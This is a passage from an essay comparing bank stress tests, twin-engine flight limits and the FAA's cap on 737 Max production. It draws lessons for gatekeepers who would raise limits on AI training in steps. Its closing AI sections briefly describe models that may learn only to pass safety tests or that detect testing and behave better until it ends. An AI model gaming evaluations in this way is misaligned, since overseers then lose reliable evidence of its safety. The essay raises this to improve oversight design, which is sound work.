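States may get even less feedback on AI compute caps than they got on whaling limits. Developers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, and incidents such as the one at Hugging Face show that some errors come to light within months. But nobody can measure the risk of losing control of a future model the way ICES measures mackerel stocks, and a cap set too high might cause no visible harm for several steps and then cause irreversible harm. Even after fifteen years of new annual evidence about their mistakes, EU ministers were still setting about seven in ten fishing limits above the scientific advice.

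## Bank stress tests: a gate that fewer and fewer banks failed

The US Federal Reserve, or Fed, has tested the country's largest banks every year since 2011 to see whether they could survive a severe recession. Until 2020, it could stop a bank that did badly from paying money to its shareholders. In an emergency version of the test in 2009, 10 of 19 banks fell short, while all 32 banks tested in 2026 passed. The banks had become much stronger by then, but the Fed had also changed which banks took the test, how it worked and what happened to a bank that did badly.

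### How a bank passes

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators divide it by risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%.

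For each test, the Fed invents a recession and projects every bank's income and losses over the next nine quarters. It uses its own models and data from the banks. Leaving out taxes and some smaller items,

stressed ratio = (starting capital + income − losses − payouts) / risk-weighted assets

The 2012 stress test assumed a recession in which unemployment rose to 13%, share prices halved and house prices fell by 21%. The Federal Reserve (2012) projected that the 19 banks tested would lose $534 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 10.1% to 6.3%. Each bank's ratio had to stay above 5% even if the bank made all its planned dividend payments and share buybacks, which reduce capital.

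The Fed also judged how well each bank identified and controlled its risks and planned its capital. It could refuse a plan on these qualitative grounds alone. In 2013 it refused BB&T's plan even though the bank's projected ratio never fell below 7.76%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2013* (2013).

Each year, banks asked the Fed to allow payouts that would leave them with less protection, and the Fed approved or refused them. The record is useful for thinking about gates in AI training, even though the Fed was never trying to raise payouts in steps.

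### Objections by year

| Year | Banks tested | Plans refused | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19 | No count in the Fed's announcement | Four banks fell below at least one minimum |
| 2013 | 18 | 2 | One qualitative, one both |
| 2014 | 30 | 5 | Four qualitative, one quantitative |
| 2015 | 31 | 2 | Qualitative |
| 2016 | 33 | 2 | Qualitative |
| 2017 | 34 | 0 | |
| 2018 | 35 | 1 | Qualitative |
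| 2019 | 18 | 0 | |

Objections peaked in 2014, when the Fed objected to five of 30 plans (Federal Reserve, 2014). It objected to two in 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2015) and two more in 2016 (Federal Reserve, 2016). From 2013 to 2016 it objected to 11 of 112 plans, or about 10%. From 2017 to 2019 it objected to one of 87.

Only two of those 12 refusals involved a projected capital shortfall, the later one in 2014. The refusals that stopped after 2016 were nearly all about poor planning and weak controls. Extra capital can't explain why they stopped, because most of those banks already had enough. Either banks had become better at planning, or the Fed had stopped assessing some of them on it.

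### Requests that shrank before the decision

In 2012 a bank could submit a smaller payout only after the Fed had objected to its plan. From 2013 the Fed showed each bank its preliminary result before deciding, and the bank could then reduce its planned payouts but not change them in any other way.

Two banks used this option in 2013. Under American Express's original plan, its lowest ratio would have been 4.97%, just below the 5% minimum. It cut its payouts, which raised the ratio to 6.42%, and the Federal Reserve did not object to the revised plan. Ally Financial also revised its plan, but its lowest ratio was still 1.52%, and the Fed rejected the plan. If the Fed had judged the original plans, two banks would have failed on quantitative grounds instead of one.

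The stress test clearly affected American Express, which kept money it had wanted to pay out. Someone who counted only refusals would miss this and might conclude that the test was too easy. But the rule also made it less risky to ask for too much, since a bank could propose a large payout, see its result and trim the request until it passed. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the test is strict and banks reduce their requests in response, or that banks have learned exactly how much they can get.

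The Fed avoided much of this confusion by publishing both ratios for any bank that revised its plan. In 2017 the combined low point was 7.2% under both the original and the revised plans, so any cuts that year were small relative to the whole industry, though they could still have mattered for a single bank.

Conditional approvals also kept the number of refusals down. In 2013 the Fed found weaknesses at Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase that needed immediate attention, but it allowed their payouts and gave them until the end of September to fix the problems and submit new plans. It could have objected then if the fixes were inadequate, but the banks would already have had months to make payouts under the plans it had criticised.

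### A narrower test, and then no pass mark

In 2017 the Fed stopped applying the qualitative test to banks it considered large but not complex. Only 13 of the 34 banks still faced it that year, according to the Fed. In 2016 the Fed had rejected the plans of two banks, Santander and Deutsche Bank Trust, according to the trade publication ABA Banking Journal. Neither was among the 13. Deutsche Bank had moved its American businesses under a new holding company, whose plan the Fed reviewed confidentially in 2017. When that company took the public test in 2018, the Fed rejected its plan on qualitative grounds.

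Santander was exempted because of its size and structure, and Deutsche Bank because of its reorganisation, not because their results had improved. Exempting a bank that had failed the test the previous year loosened the requirements without new evidence that the bank had improved, though there was a case for sparing simpler banks the work, since the collapse of one would probably do less damage. The Fed noted that the 13 banks still taking the qualitative test also had weaknesses and fell short of its expectations. ABA Banking Journal reports that virtually all banks met those expectations by the round with 18 banks, which better supports the later decision to drop the qualitative objection.

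In 2020 the Fed stopped grading banks pass or fail altogether. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, it ended objections based on the numbers and adopted a stress capital buffer, which is capital that each bank must hold on top of the basic minimum. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) explains how the buffer is calculated. Michael Barr is a Fed governor who worked on the first test in 2009 and later ran the Fed's bank supervision.

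buffer = fall in the ratio during the test + one year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%

If a bank's ratio falls by 4 percentage points in the test and its dividends would use another 0.5 points, its buffer is 4.5%. If the ratio falls by 1.6 points and the dividends are the same, the sum is 2.1%, so the floor applies. Qualitative objections also ended, and examiners now review a bank's planning as part of ordinary supervision.

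A buffer has two advantages over a yes-or-no decision. The Fed can respond to a slightly bad result with a slightly higher requirement, instead of having to either publicly reject a doubtful plan or approve it. And a bank that does worse than its rivals must hold more capital even if every bank passes. But the buffer tied every detail of the Fed's models to how much capital banks had to hold, which gave banks more reason to dispute those details. Their trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024.

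### Showing banks the test

The banks argued that the Fed should publish its models and scenarios for public comment before using them to set a legal requirement. The Fed largely agreed. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed opening the test to comment. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it invited the public to examine the models.

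Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, defended the proposals in a statement from the Federal Reserve (2025). She described them as a matter of due process and said the Fed shouldn't wait for a threatened lawsuit before fixing a known problem. The due process argument is reasonable because a bank that must hold billions more in capital under a formula has a fair claim to see the formula, and outsiders might find errors that the Fed's staff missed.

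Barr voted against the changes. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicts a "one-way ratchet" on capital requirements. Banks will object to any part of a model that makes them hold more capital and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate risk. If the Fed corrects only the errors that people complain about, the models will get milder even if each correction is right. Other groups can comment too, but few have as much money at stake or as many analysts.

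He also expects banks to learn the test. In the late 2010s some banks bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, yet they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prices that soon became prohibitive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, but the banks had done this without seeing the full models.

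Barr also cites a government stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the American mortgage market. Before the 2008 crisis, the test had become so formulaic that it missed their growing risks. He fears that a long comment process will make the Fed's models equally slow to change. Publication is also hard to reverse, because banks that have studied a model will still know how it works.

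In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026) complained in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that this left the buffers at "outdated levels". But the freeze may have kept requirements up. Banks' ratios fell less in the 2026 test than in any since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*), so a normal update would probably have lowered many buffers.

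The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6 to 1. The Fed will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Not all of the new rules make the test milder. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, 鲍 writes that banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes a year, and that the Fed will use whichever does more damage.

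According to the same report, the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Averaging, which begins in 2028, could do this alone. When a requirement is the average of the last two results, its yearly change is half the difference between results two years apart. If results vary randomly from year to year, the typical change is half as large as before. But if a bank really becomes riskier, and its projected fall goes from 3 points to 5 and stays there, its buffer will rise by only 1 point in the first year and won't reach the right level until the second. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) similarly objects that averaging reduces volatility in the requirements without making banks less fragile.

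### Stronger banks or an easier test

Capital ratios are the best evidence that the banks themselves improved. According to the Federal Reserve, their combined ratio rose from 5.5% in early 2009 to 12.5% at the end of 2016, and their capital grew by more than $750 billion. Even at the worst point of the 2017 test, their projected ratio was higher than their actual ratio in early 2009.

The published results also make it hard to attribute the passes of those years to an easier test. Between the 2012 and 2017 tests, the projected fall in the banks' combined capital ratio grew from 3.8 to 5.3 percentage points, while their starting ratio rose from 10.1% to 12.5%. With their 2012 starting ratio, a 5.3-point fall would have left them at 4.8%, below the 5% they needed in 2012. This comparison is rough because the definition of capital and the group of banks changed in between, and the larger fall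 may partly reflect larger planned payouts.

In the 2026 test, the ratio fell only 1.6 points, from 12.8% to 11.2%. This was the smallest fall among the comparable tests, which go back to 2020. The 5.3-point fall in 2017 isn't comparable because the Fed now leaves dividends and share purchases out of the projected fall.

The Federal Reserve's full announcement (2026) describes a scenario about as severe as the previous year's. Loan losses were higher, but higher interest income more than offset the increase. The Fed attributes the extra income to the banks' recent performance and to a smaller drop in interest rates in the scenario. Only the first would be a real strength, because the second depends on the kind of recession the Fed chose for the test. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the result to the scenario and finds no improvement in the quality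 of the banks' loans. This explanation is plausible but goes further than the announcement supports, because the Fed doesn't say how much of the extra income came from each cause.

Comparing the scenarios directly doesn't settle the question either. Unemployment peaked at 10% in the 2026 scenario and 13% in the 2012 scenario, but actual unemployment was already close to 9% before the 2012 test. House prices fell further in the 2026 scenario, by 30% compared with 21% in 2012. Barr thought the proposed 2026 scenario was at the low end of severity compared with earlier tests.

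Giving the same banks two different tests makes it easier to separate the two explanations, and Barr cites such a comparison. If the Fed had used its proposed new models for credit, market and operational risk in the 2024 or 2025 test, the same banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, a difference worth about $115 billion across the industry. The Fed's proposal also included a new model of bank revenue, which it expected to offset most of this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last because the revenue model relies on estimates from the banks, which would then have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

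GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, compared the results of the Fed's stress tests for 2013 to 2015 with those of the tests banks ran on themselves. On average, the banks' own tests left their capital ratios between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points higher than the Fed's did. Some of the gap may come from a rule that let banks assume they would cut payouts in the recessions they designed for their own tests. But the Fed also required banks to pass their own tests, which gave them a reason to design mild ones.

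Fed staff told the auditors that they could catch overly mild tests through the qualitative review. The auditors were less sure, because a bank could make subtle choices that no reviewer would recognise as manipulation. A few months after the audit, the Fed, for its own reasons, stopped applying that review to most of the banks. This removed the safeguard that had made the risk of overly mild tests seem tolerable.

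Extra capital probably explains most of the quantitative passes up to 2017. The Fed rejected fewer capital plans on qualitative grounds partly because banks planned better and partly because it exempted some banks, including one that had just failed. The Fed's own explanation of the most recent results leaves room for both stronger banks and a milder scenario. The changes of 2025 and 2026 followed a lawsuit, and nobody defended them mainly with new evidence that banks were safer. They will amount to drift if capital requirements fall, as Barr predicts. If requirements stay level, as the Fed expects, the changes will mostly have made the rules more stable and the test easier to study.

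### Reading a run of passes in AI

An AI gatekeeper that rarely refused approval would face the same uncertainty with less information. We know the banks improved because the Fed can check a bank's capital separately from its stress test, but there is no equivalent figure for an AI model's safety. If models began passing their safety tests more easily, most of the evidence that they had become safer would come from those same tests.

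Second attempts would also be harder to interpret for AI models than for banks. When American Express cut its payouts, it kept money that would have covered losses. A developer whose model fails a test can train it further and resubmit it, but the extra training might remove the fault or might only teach the model to pass that test. A gatekeeper would need to record both the first and last results, as the Fed did in 2013, and then test the revised model on tasks the developer hadn't seen.

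The refusal rate could also fall because developers drop out of the count. A regulator might exempt smaller companies from the demanding tests after a few quiet years, which could lower the rate without making any model safer. It would be a bad sign if the exempt companies included one that had recently failed the tests.

Banks learned the Fed's test by studying past scenarios, and AI developers can do the same with safety tests. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test is over. Bank managers can tidy up the accounts before a stress test, but the bank's loans don't behave differently during it.

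Keeping tests secret would help but would revive the banks' complaint. A company that can't train its next model because of a test will have its lawyers ask what the test measured. One compromise is to publish the standard and the method but keep the particular tasks secret and replace them often. Barr says the Fed did roughly this before the lawsuit, and the banks still wanted to see the parts it kept secret.

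Whenever a gatekeeper changes its tests, it could run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both results. If the model does much better on the new version, the gatekeeper would have to explain why before anyone counted the next pass as progress.

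## Aviation: longer flights on two engines and faster production of the 737

The Federal Reserve can check a bank's capital without running a stress test, and aviation regulators can check jet engines even more easily because airlines report every in-flight shutdown. Over about thirty years, regulators used those reports to extend how far twin-engine airliners may fly from the nearest suitable airport, from 60 minutes to as many as 370. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a new 737 Max in flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited how many of the jets Boeing could build each month. The FAA has been raising that limit since, but nobody can count factory mistakes as reliably as engine shutdowns, so it has had to judge Boeing's progress by indirect signs.

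### Sixty minutes from an airport

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but more slowly and at a lower altitude. In 1953, when most airliners had piston engines that failed fairly often, American regulators required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. The rule left most ocean routes to aircraft with three or four engines.

Jet engines turned out to be far more reliable. Chiles (2007) dates the first American exception to 1977, when the FAA allowed up to 75 minutes for flights in the Caribbean. The FAA was slower to accept longer crossings. When a Boeing director asked about an exemption in the early 1980s, the head of the FAA told him it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine planes fly long routes over water.

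The FAA changed its position within a few years. In February 1985 the airline TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under a new 120-minute limit. The rules for these flights became known as ETOPS, short for extended-range twin-engine operations. The 767 burned about 3.2 tonnes less fuel per hour than the three-engine aircraft TWA had used on the route, and TWA paid $2.6 million per aircraft to make its 767s eligible. Airlines and manufacturers therefore had strong commercial reasons from the beginning to want the limit raised.

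### A longer limit and a stricter test

Regulators approve a type of aircraft for these flights mainly on the basis of how often its engines shut down. They measure use in engine-hours, so a twin-engine aircraft that flies for one hour adds two. FAA rules normally require a new combination of aircraft and engine to accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours in service, though the agency can accept fewer if the applicant has other relevant experience. For a limit of up to 120 minutes, the average shutdown rate over the past 12 months must normally be no more than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours. The maximum is 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. According to AOPA's *Turbine Pilot*, a shutdown counts whatever its cause, so a manufacturer can't improve the figure by reclassifying a failure the way NASA did when it decided that a cracked turbine blade didn't count as a failure.

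The effect of the stricter rates is easy to underestimate, because an aircraft loses all power only if both engines stop. Let λ be the chance that one engine shuts down in an hour, *h* the length of the flight in hours and *t* the hours needed to reach an airport on one engine. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing the second during a diversion is roughly

2*h*λ × *t*λ = 2*ht*λ²

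The risk is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate, so halving the rate offsets a diversion four times as long. The table applies the formula to an eight-hour flight, assuming that the engines only just meet the required rate and that every diversion takes the maximum time.

| Year | Limit | Aircraft | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Calculated chance of losing both engines |
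|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Boeing 767 | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Boeing 767 | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | Boeing 777, North Pacific only | 0.02 | 1 in 45 million |
| 2011 | 330 minutes | Boeing 777 | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |
| 2014 | 370 minutes | Airbus A350 | 0.01 | 1 in 101 million |

Between 1985 and 2014 the limit roughly tripled, while the calculated risk per flight fell to about an eighth of what it had been. Without the risk figures, the five successive increases in the limit might suggest a ratchet. The steps also didn't get steadily larger or closer together. Twelve years separated the second from the third, which added the fewest minutes.

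Two of the steps raised the calculated risk, because regulators extended the time without requiring a better shutdown rate. The 207-minute limit is 180 minutes plus 15%. Airlines wanted it for days when airports along the North Pacific route were closed and flights would otherwise have to take a longer path or stay on the ground. Although the reason was convenience, the engines had been doing better than the rules required, so regulators were giving up a little of a margin they had already measured. Defense Daily reported that the fleet had shown a rate of 0.01 in recent years, half the maximum for 180 minutes. At that rate, one engine would shut down about once in 6,200 eight-hour flights, and the calculated chance of losing both within 207 minutes would be about 1 in 180 million.

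The 250,000 engine-hours are enough for a rough estimate of the shutdown rate. Engines that just met the 0.05 standard would shut down about 12 times in that period, and engines that just met the 0.02 standard about five times. A type with a true rate of 0.04, twice the maximum for 180-minute approval, would have only about a 7% chance of recording five shutdowns or fewer. Rates of 0.02 and 0.01 are harder to tell apart. A type with a true rate of 0.02 would have about a 12% chance of recording no more than two shutdowns and so appearing to meet the strictest standard. Airlines keep reporting shutdowns after approval, so the uncertainty shrinks as more aircraft enter service.

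### The 777's approval before its first passengers

Until 1995, regulators let a twin-engine aircraft fly farther from airports only after airlines had gained experience with it under a shorter limit. It first flew close to airports, then up to 120 minutes away, and then up to 180. Boeing designed the 777 to skip this sequence, since a large twin-engine aircraft that had to spend years near land would have been hard to sell to airlines that wanted it for ocean routes. On 30 May 1995, the FAA approved the first version for 180 minutes, eight days before it carried paying passengers.

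The FAA accepted engineering and test evidence for the 777 in place of service hours. Boeing studied the causes of engine shutdowns on earlier aircraft and designed the 777 to avoid them. It flew about 1,000 test flights intended to resemble airline service, and eight 180-minute flights on one engine.

European regulators allowed the same aircraft only 120 minutes at first and wanted a year of trouble-free service before granting 180. Their objection was statistically sound. If each of the 1,000 test flights had lasted three hours, the two engines would have run for a combined 6,000 hours. Engines that shut down ten times as often as the 180-minute standard allowed would still have had a 30% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, Boeing would have needed about 150,000 engine-hours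 without a shutdown.

So the tests could not have measured the 777's reliability, and the American approval depended on whether engineers had correctly identified what makes engines stop. They could draw on decades of airline service with jet engines, and manufacturers could trace most shutdowns to a particular part or procedure, but a design review can only rule out problems that somebody has thought of.

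The Europeans' concern turned out to have some basis. In 1997 British Airways temporarily took its 777s off transatlantic routes because bearings in the engine gearboxes were wearing out. The episode shows that a modern engine could pass extensive tests and then develop a fault in service. It doesn't prove that the FAA's original decision was wrong, because those engines came from a different manufacturer than the ones in the first approval. The airline could deal with the fault by keeping the aircraft closer to airports until the manufacturer had a fix.

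In October 2014, European regulators went further than the FAA had in 1995 by approving the A350 for diversions of up to 370 minutes before Airbus had delivered the first one. Of all the steps, this one looks most like a ratchet, because the Europeans had resisted an exception for one aircraft and then made it an ordinary way to approve another, with a limit twice as long. But they also had new evidence from nearly twenty years of 777 flights, which had shown that designing and testing for long diversions from the start could work. The relaxation seems justified only by the method's record, since the A350's own engine did not yet have one.

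### Failures that reach both engines

The formula assumes that engines fail independently, and the most worrying cases are those in which they don't. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic after a maintenance error. Both engines ran out of fuel, and the pilots glided to a runway in the Azores. All 306 people aboard survived. Extra engines would not have helped an aircraft without fuel, and they do not always help with other maintenance errors. In 1983 mechanics left the O-rings off the same part on all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three stopped near Miami before the crew restarted one.

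Regulators responded to such risks with rules that covered more than engines. In its case for a new rule on extended flights, the FAA (2007) treated fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure separately. Chiles explains that the biggest changes affected aircraft with three or four engines, which the earlier programme had not covered. A cargo fire six hours from land is as dangerous on an aircraft with four engines as on one with two. Supporters of twin-engine aircraft had argued, in AOPA's summary, that aircraft approved for these flights might be safer than older ones with more engines, because they had more backup systems and stricter maintenance.

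The record since 1985 supports allowing longer flights on two engines. No airline has lost a twin-engine plane on an extended flight because both engines failed for unrelated reasons. Planes have sometimes had to fly a long way on one engine. In 2003, a United Airlines 777 did so for about three hours before landing in Hawaii. The record is less informative about the longest diversions, because few routes go that far from an airport and few engines fail at the point farthest from one.

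Regulators have also lowered the limit. In April 2018 they cut it from 330 to 140 minutes for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines, after inspectors found cracks in compressor blades. If one engine stopped, the other would have to run hard for a long time, which could break its weakened blades. The formula would not have accounted for this, because the first failure made the second more likely. Regulators acted without waiting for an aircraft to lose both engines, and airlines had to change routes and schedules they had built around the longer limit.

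A process that nearly always raises its limits can therefore be sound. Engines became more reliable, and regulators asked for lower engine shutdown rates at most of the higher limits and were willing to reverse an approval. Commercial pressure was present throughout, but the people applying it had to produce a shutdown rate that others could check.

### The door plug and the cap of 38

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 Max 9, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline didn't need. Everyone survived. Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production* recounts that federal investigators found the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. KGW, a Portland television station, reports that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton,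 Washington, had left the bolts off after maintenance work in October 2023.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and stopped Boeing from increasing production beyond 38 Max jets a month. This restricted the pace of work in response to a fault in its quality. The two are plausibly linked, because rushing makes it more likely that an aircraft will move down the line before workers have finished a job. Boeing calls this "travelled work", and it played a part in the door plug failure. Boeing's chief financial officer conceded after the accident that the company had for years "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right".

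The cap also gave Boeing a reason to fix its problems, since it could not increase production until the FAA was satisfied. FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) reports that a six-week audit found failures to follow the rules on manufacturing, on handling and storing parts, and on checking the product. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, which arrived in May 2024. Boeing had to strengthen its system for employees to report safety concerns, simplify work instructions, train staff better, supervise suppliers more closely and increase internal audits. Senior FAA officials then met Boeing every week to discuss its performance figures and reviewed its progress every month.

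Boeing's plan included sensible measures, such as the share of workers rated proficient, hours spent redoing work, parts shortages and the number of unfinished jobs that travelled with an aircraft. But the FAA's public account gives no value that any of them had to reach before the production cap could rise. Airlines seeking a 180-minute limit knew they needed engines with a rate of no more than 0.02 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, while outsiders had no comparable figure for raising production to 42 jets a month.

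### From 38 to 42, and then to 47

For more than a year, Boeing's own difficulties, including a strike in late 2024, limited production more than the cap did. The aviation consultancy CAPA reports that output settled at 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025. Boeing then planned to ask for 42. The FAA approved that rate on 17 October 2025, 21 months after the accident but only about four to six months after Boeing reached the old cap. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that safety inspectors extensively reviewed the production lines before the decision.

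| Max jets a month | Boeing's plan | FAA decision | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Approval in late 2025 | Approved 17 October 2025 | Roughly the current rate |
| 47 | Summer 2026 | Review complete by 27 May 2026 | Expected in early 2027 |
| 52 | Early 2027 | None announced | Not before mid-2027 |
| 63 | No date | None announced | Long-term target |

Boeing discussed later production increases before the FAA had approved earlier ones. Assembly Magazine reports that in September 2025, a month before the FAA approved 42 737s a month, chief executive Kelly Ortberg was already predicting a rate of about 47. After the approval, he described increases of five jets a month, about six months apart. *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Boeing was aiming for 63 a month in the long run and studying rates of up to 70.

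The FAA completed its review for 47 aircraft a month a little over seven months after approving 42. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* (2026) reports that Boeing had tested its system at the higher rate before the final review began. That may be why the company passed, and it makes two approvals out of two weak evidence of how strict the FAA was. News reports disagree about whether a cap still existed. A Reuters report summarised in Shafaqna's *Boeing's new step to boost production* (2026) says the FAA removed it in October 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as still capped at 42 in May 2026. Either way, Boeing went through an FAA review before the next increase.

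The two approvals fit the worry about staged escalation, because the second came much sooner than the first and allowed a slightly larger step, of 12% instead of 11%. But Boeing's wing shop in Renton was too slow for the company to reach 47 aircraft a month by the summer of 2026, as it had hoped. In October, AviationPros' *Boeing Won’t Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says* (2026) reported that the work of stabilising production at 47 would last into early 2027. AviationPros' *Boeing’s Max Deliveries Fall To Lowest Count in a Year* (2026) adds that Boeing would not go to 52 until mid-2027. On Ortberg's schedule of one step every six months, 52 would have followed 42 after a year, but it will now take at least 20 months.

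Boeing's plans for more capacity were also ahead of the approvals. It had been working on a fourth production line, in Everett, Washington, since 2023. On 23 November 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the FAA had added the 737 to Boeing's production certificate for Everett. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver jets from the new line or speed up production. It had already assembled the first jet there, so a long delay would leave an expensive factory hall underused.

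Ortberg gave a better reason for the new line than speed alone when he said in May that Renton could not reach 57 aircraft a month, as Boeing had once hoped, with its current safety and quality processes. Boeing could have asked to loosen those processes but chose to build elsewhere instead. If it still doesn't try to loosen them when the next target slips, that will be stronger evidence of a changed culture than any of its public promises.

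### Pressure on the company and the regulator

*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54, but the same kinds of problem persisted. Inspectors largely chose what to inspect based on their own experience and whatever was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays, although workers did some tasks only at other times.

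The inspector general also found that the FAA had not enforced its requirement that Boeing give enough detail about allegations of undue pressure on Boeing employees who carry out inspections and other tasks for the FAA. FAA managers began a process to give that group of employees more authority without knowing that investigations into such allegations were still open. Similarly, warnings at NASA did not reach the people making the decision.

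The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the factory from internal documents, which showed that workers still felt pressure to put speed before quality. Both reports show that the number of inspections is poor evidence of their quality. However, they appeared about a year before the FAA approved 42 planes a month, so they don't establish that its later reviews had the same weaknesses.

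The FAA gave Boeing back some authority to certify aircraft shortly before raising the cap. The agency had issued the final safety certificate for every new 737 Max itself since November 2019. From 29 September 2025, according to the FAA (2025), Boeing and the agency would issue certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch the production process. That argument is reasonable, because the FAA had certified the Alaska Airlines jet that left the factory without the bolts. But the agency relaxed two controls within three weeks, which would make it harder to identify the cause if quality got worse. The alternating weeks could at least help it compare defects in the jets it had approved with defects in those Boeing had approved.

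Investors preferred speed. Boeing's shares rose by as much as 3.7% in May, when Ortberg announced the review for building 47 a month. They fell by almost 11% on 27 October, when he confirmed the delay, according to *Boeing Aktie* (2026) from the German investment site AktienCheck. Ortberg told CNBC that day, "Everybody wants us to go faster, but we're going to do it right." A chief executive would say that whether or not it was true, but Ortberg had just accepted a large cost for going slower.

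In November Boeing announced it would cut about 5% of its commercial aircraft workforce because slower production had left it overstaffed. CNA's *Boeing leaves open possibility of more layoffs amid stalled production plans* reports that the engineers' union, SPEEA, asked whether more cuts would follow and got no clear answer. The union complained about jobs, not about being told to hurry. Still, people who think their jobs depend on the next production increase may be less willing to report a problem that would delay it.

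### Counting shutdowns and judging a factory

Engine shutdowns are easy to identify, and regulators know how many hours the engines ran, so they can calculate a shutdown rate and compare it with a threshold they published in advance. The FAA had no such rate for Boeing's production, although it had more than 6,800 final assembly processes to oversee on the 737 and 787. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's database recorded a manufacturing process only when an inspector found something wrong. The FAA therefore didn't know which other processes its inspectors had checked and couldn't calculate how often checks found a problem.

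The indirect signs have improved. *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*, a newspaper report reposted by HeadTopics, describes a change in how Boeing decides whether an aircraft is ready to move along the line. Boeing now applies common criteria, where each team used to decide at its own discretion. The company's vice president of quality says this has helped to halve travelled work. Since travelled work contributed to the door plug failure, the reduction is evidence that the danger has fallen. But the figure comes from Boeing, and the recorded amount could also fall if workers became less careful about recording unfinished jobs.

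Counting dangerous defects would not help much at the current scale of production. Boeing delivered 395 Max jets in the first ten months of 2026. Even if inspectors could establish that none had a defect as serious as the missing bolts, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 1 in 130 aircraft, far too high to reassure a passenger. Airlines can measure rare engine failures because their engines run for so many hours, but a factory that builds about 500 aircraft a year produces too few to measure rare defects. The FAA therefore has to look at the conditions that make a serious mistake more likely.

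On that evidence, the increase to 42 a month was probably justified relaxation. Boeing had kept to 38 for several months, inspectors had reviewed the lines, and the step was small. The increase to 47 is harder to assess from outside, because the FAA again cited extensive reviews without giving results, and the factory then took much longer than expected to reach the approved rate. The slow wing shop doesn't show that the aircraft were unsafe, but it suggests that a successful test at 47 a month was weaker evidence than it seemed of the rate Boeing could sustain.

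A gatekeeper for AI training would mostly have evidence of the second kind. Developers can count how often a model breaks a rule per thousand tasks. This resembles an engine shutdown rate, but the tasks usually come from a test, whereas the 250,000 engine-hours come from ordinary flights.

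## Rules meant to stop the drift

A gatekeeper for AI training is unlikely to have a measure as reliable as an engine shutdown rate. Designers of a limit that rises in steps can still write rules that make drift harder when the evidence is thin. Nobody has tried such rules on a compute cap, so most of what we know about them comes from companies that develop new products, American state legislatures and the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

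Weak gates are common in product companies. Robert Cooper, a business professor, developed the Stage-Gate system, in which managers review a new product at several points and decide whether to fund the next stage. He complains that the gates often "lack teeth" because managers hardly ever stop a project. By the halfway point, a project has momentum from company politics, the money already spent and its place in the budget. In many of the firms he investigated, managers never intended to kill a project after first approving it.

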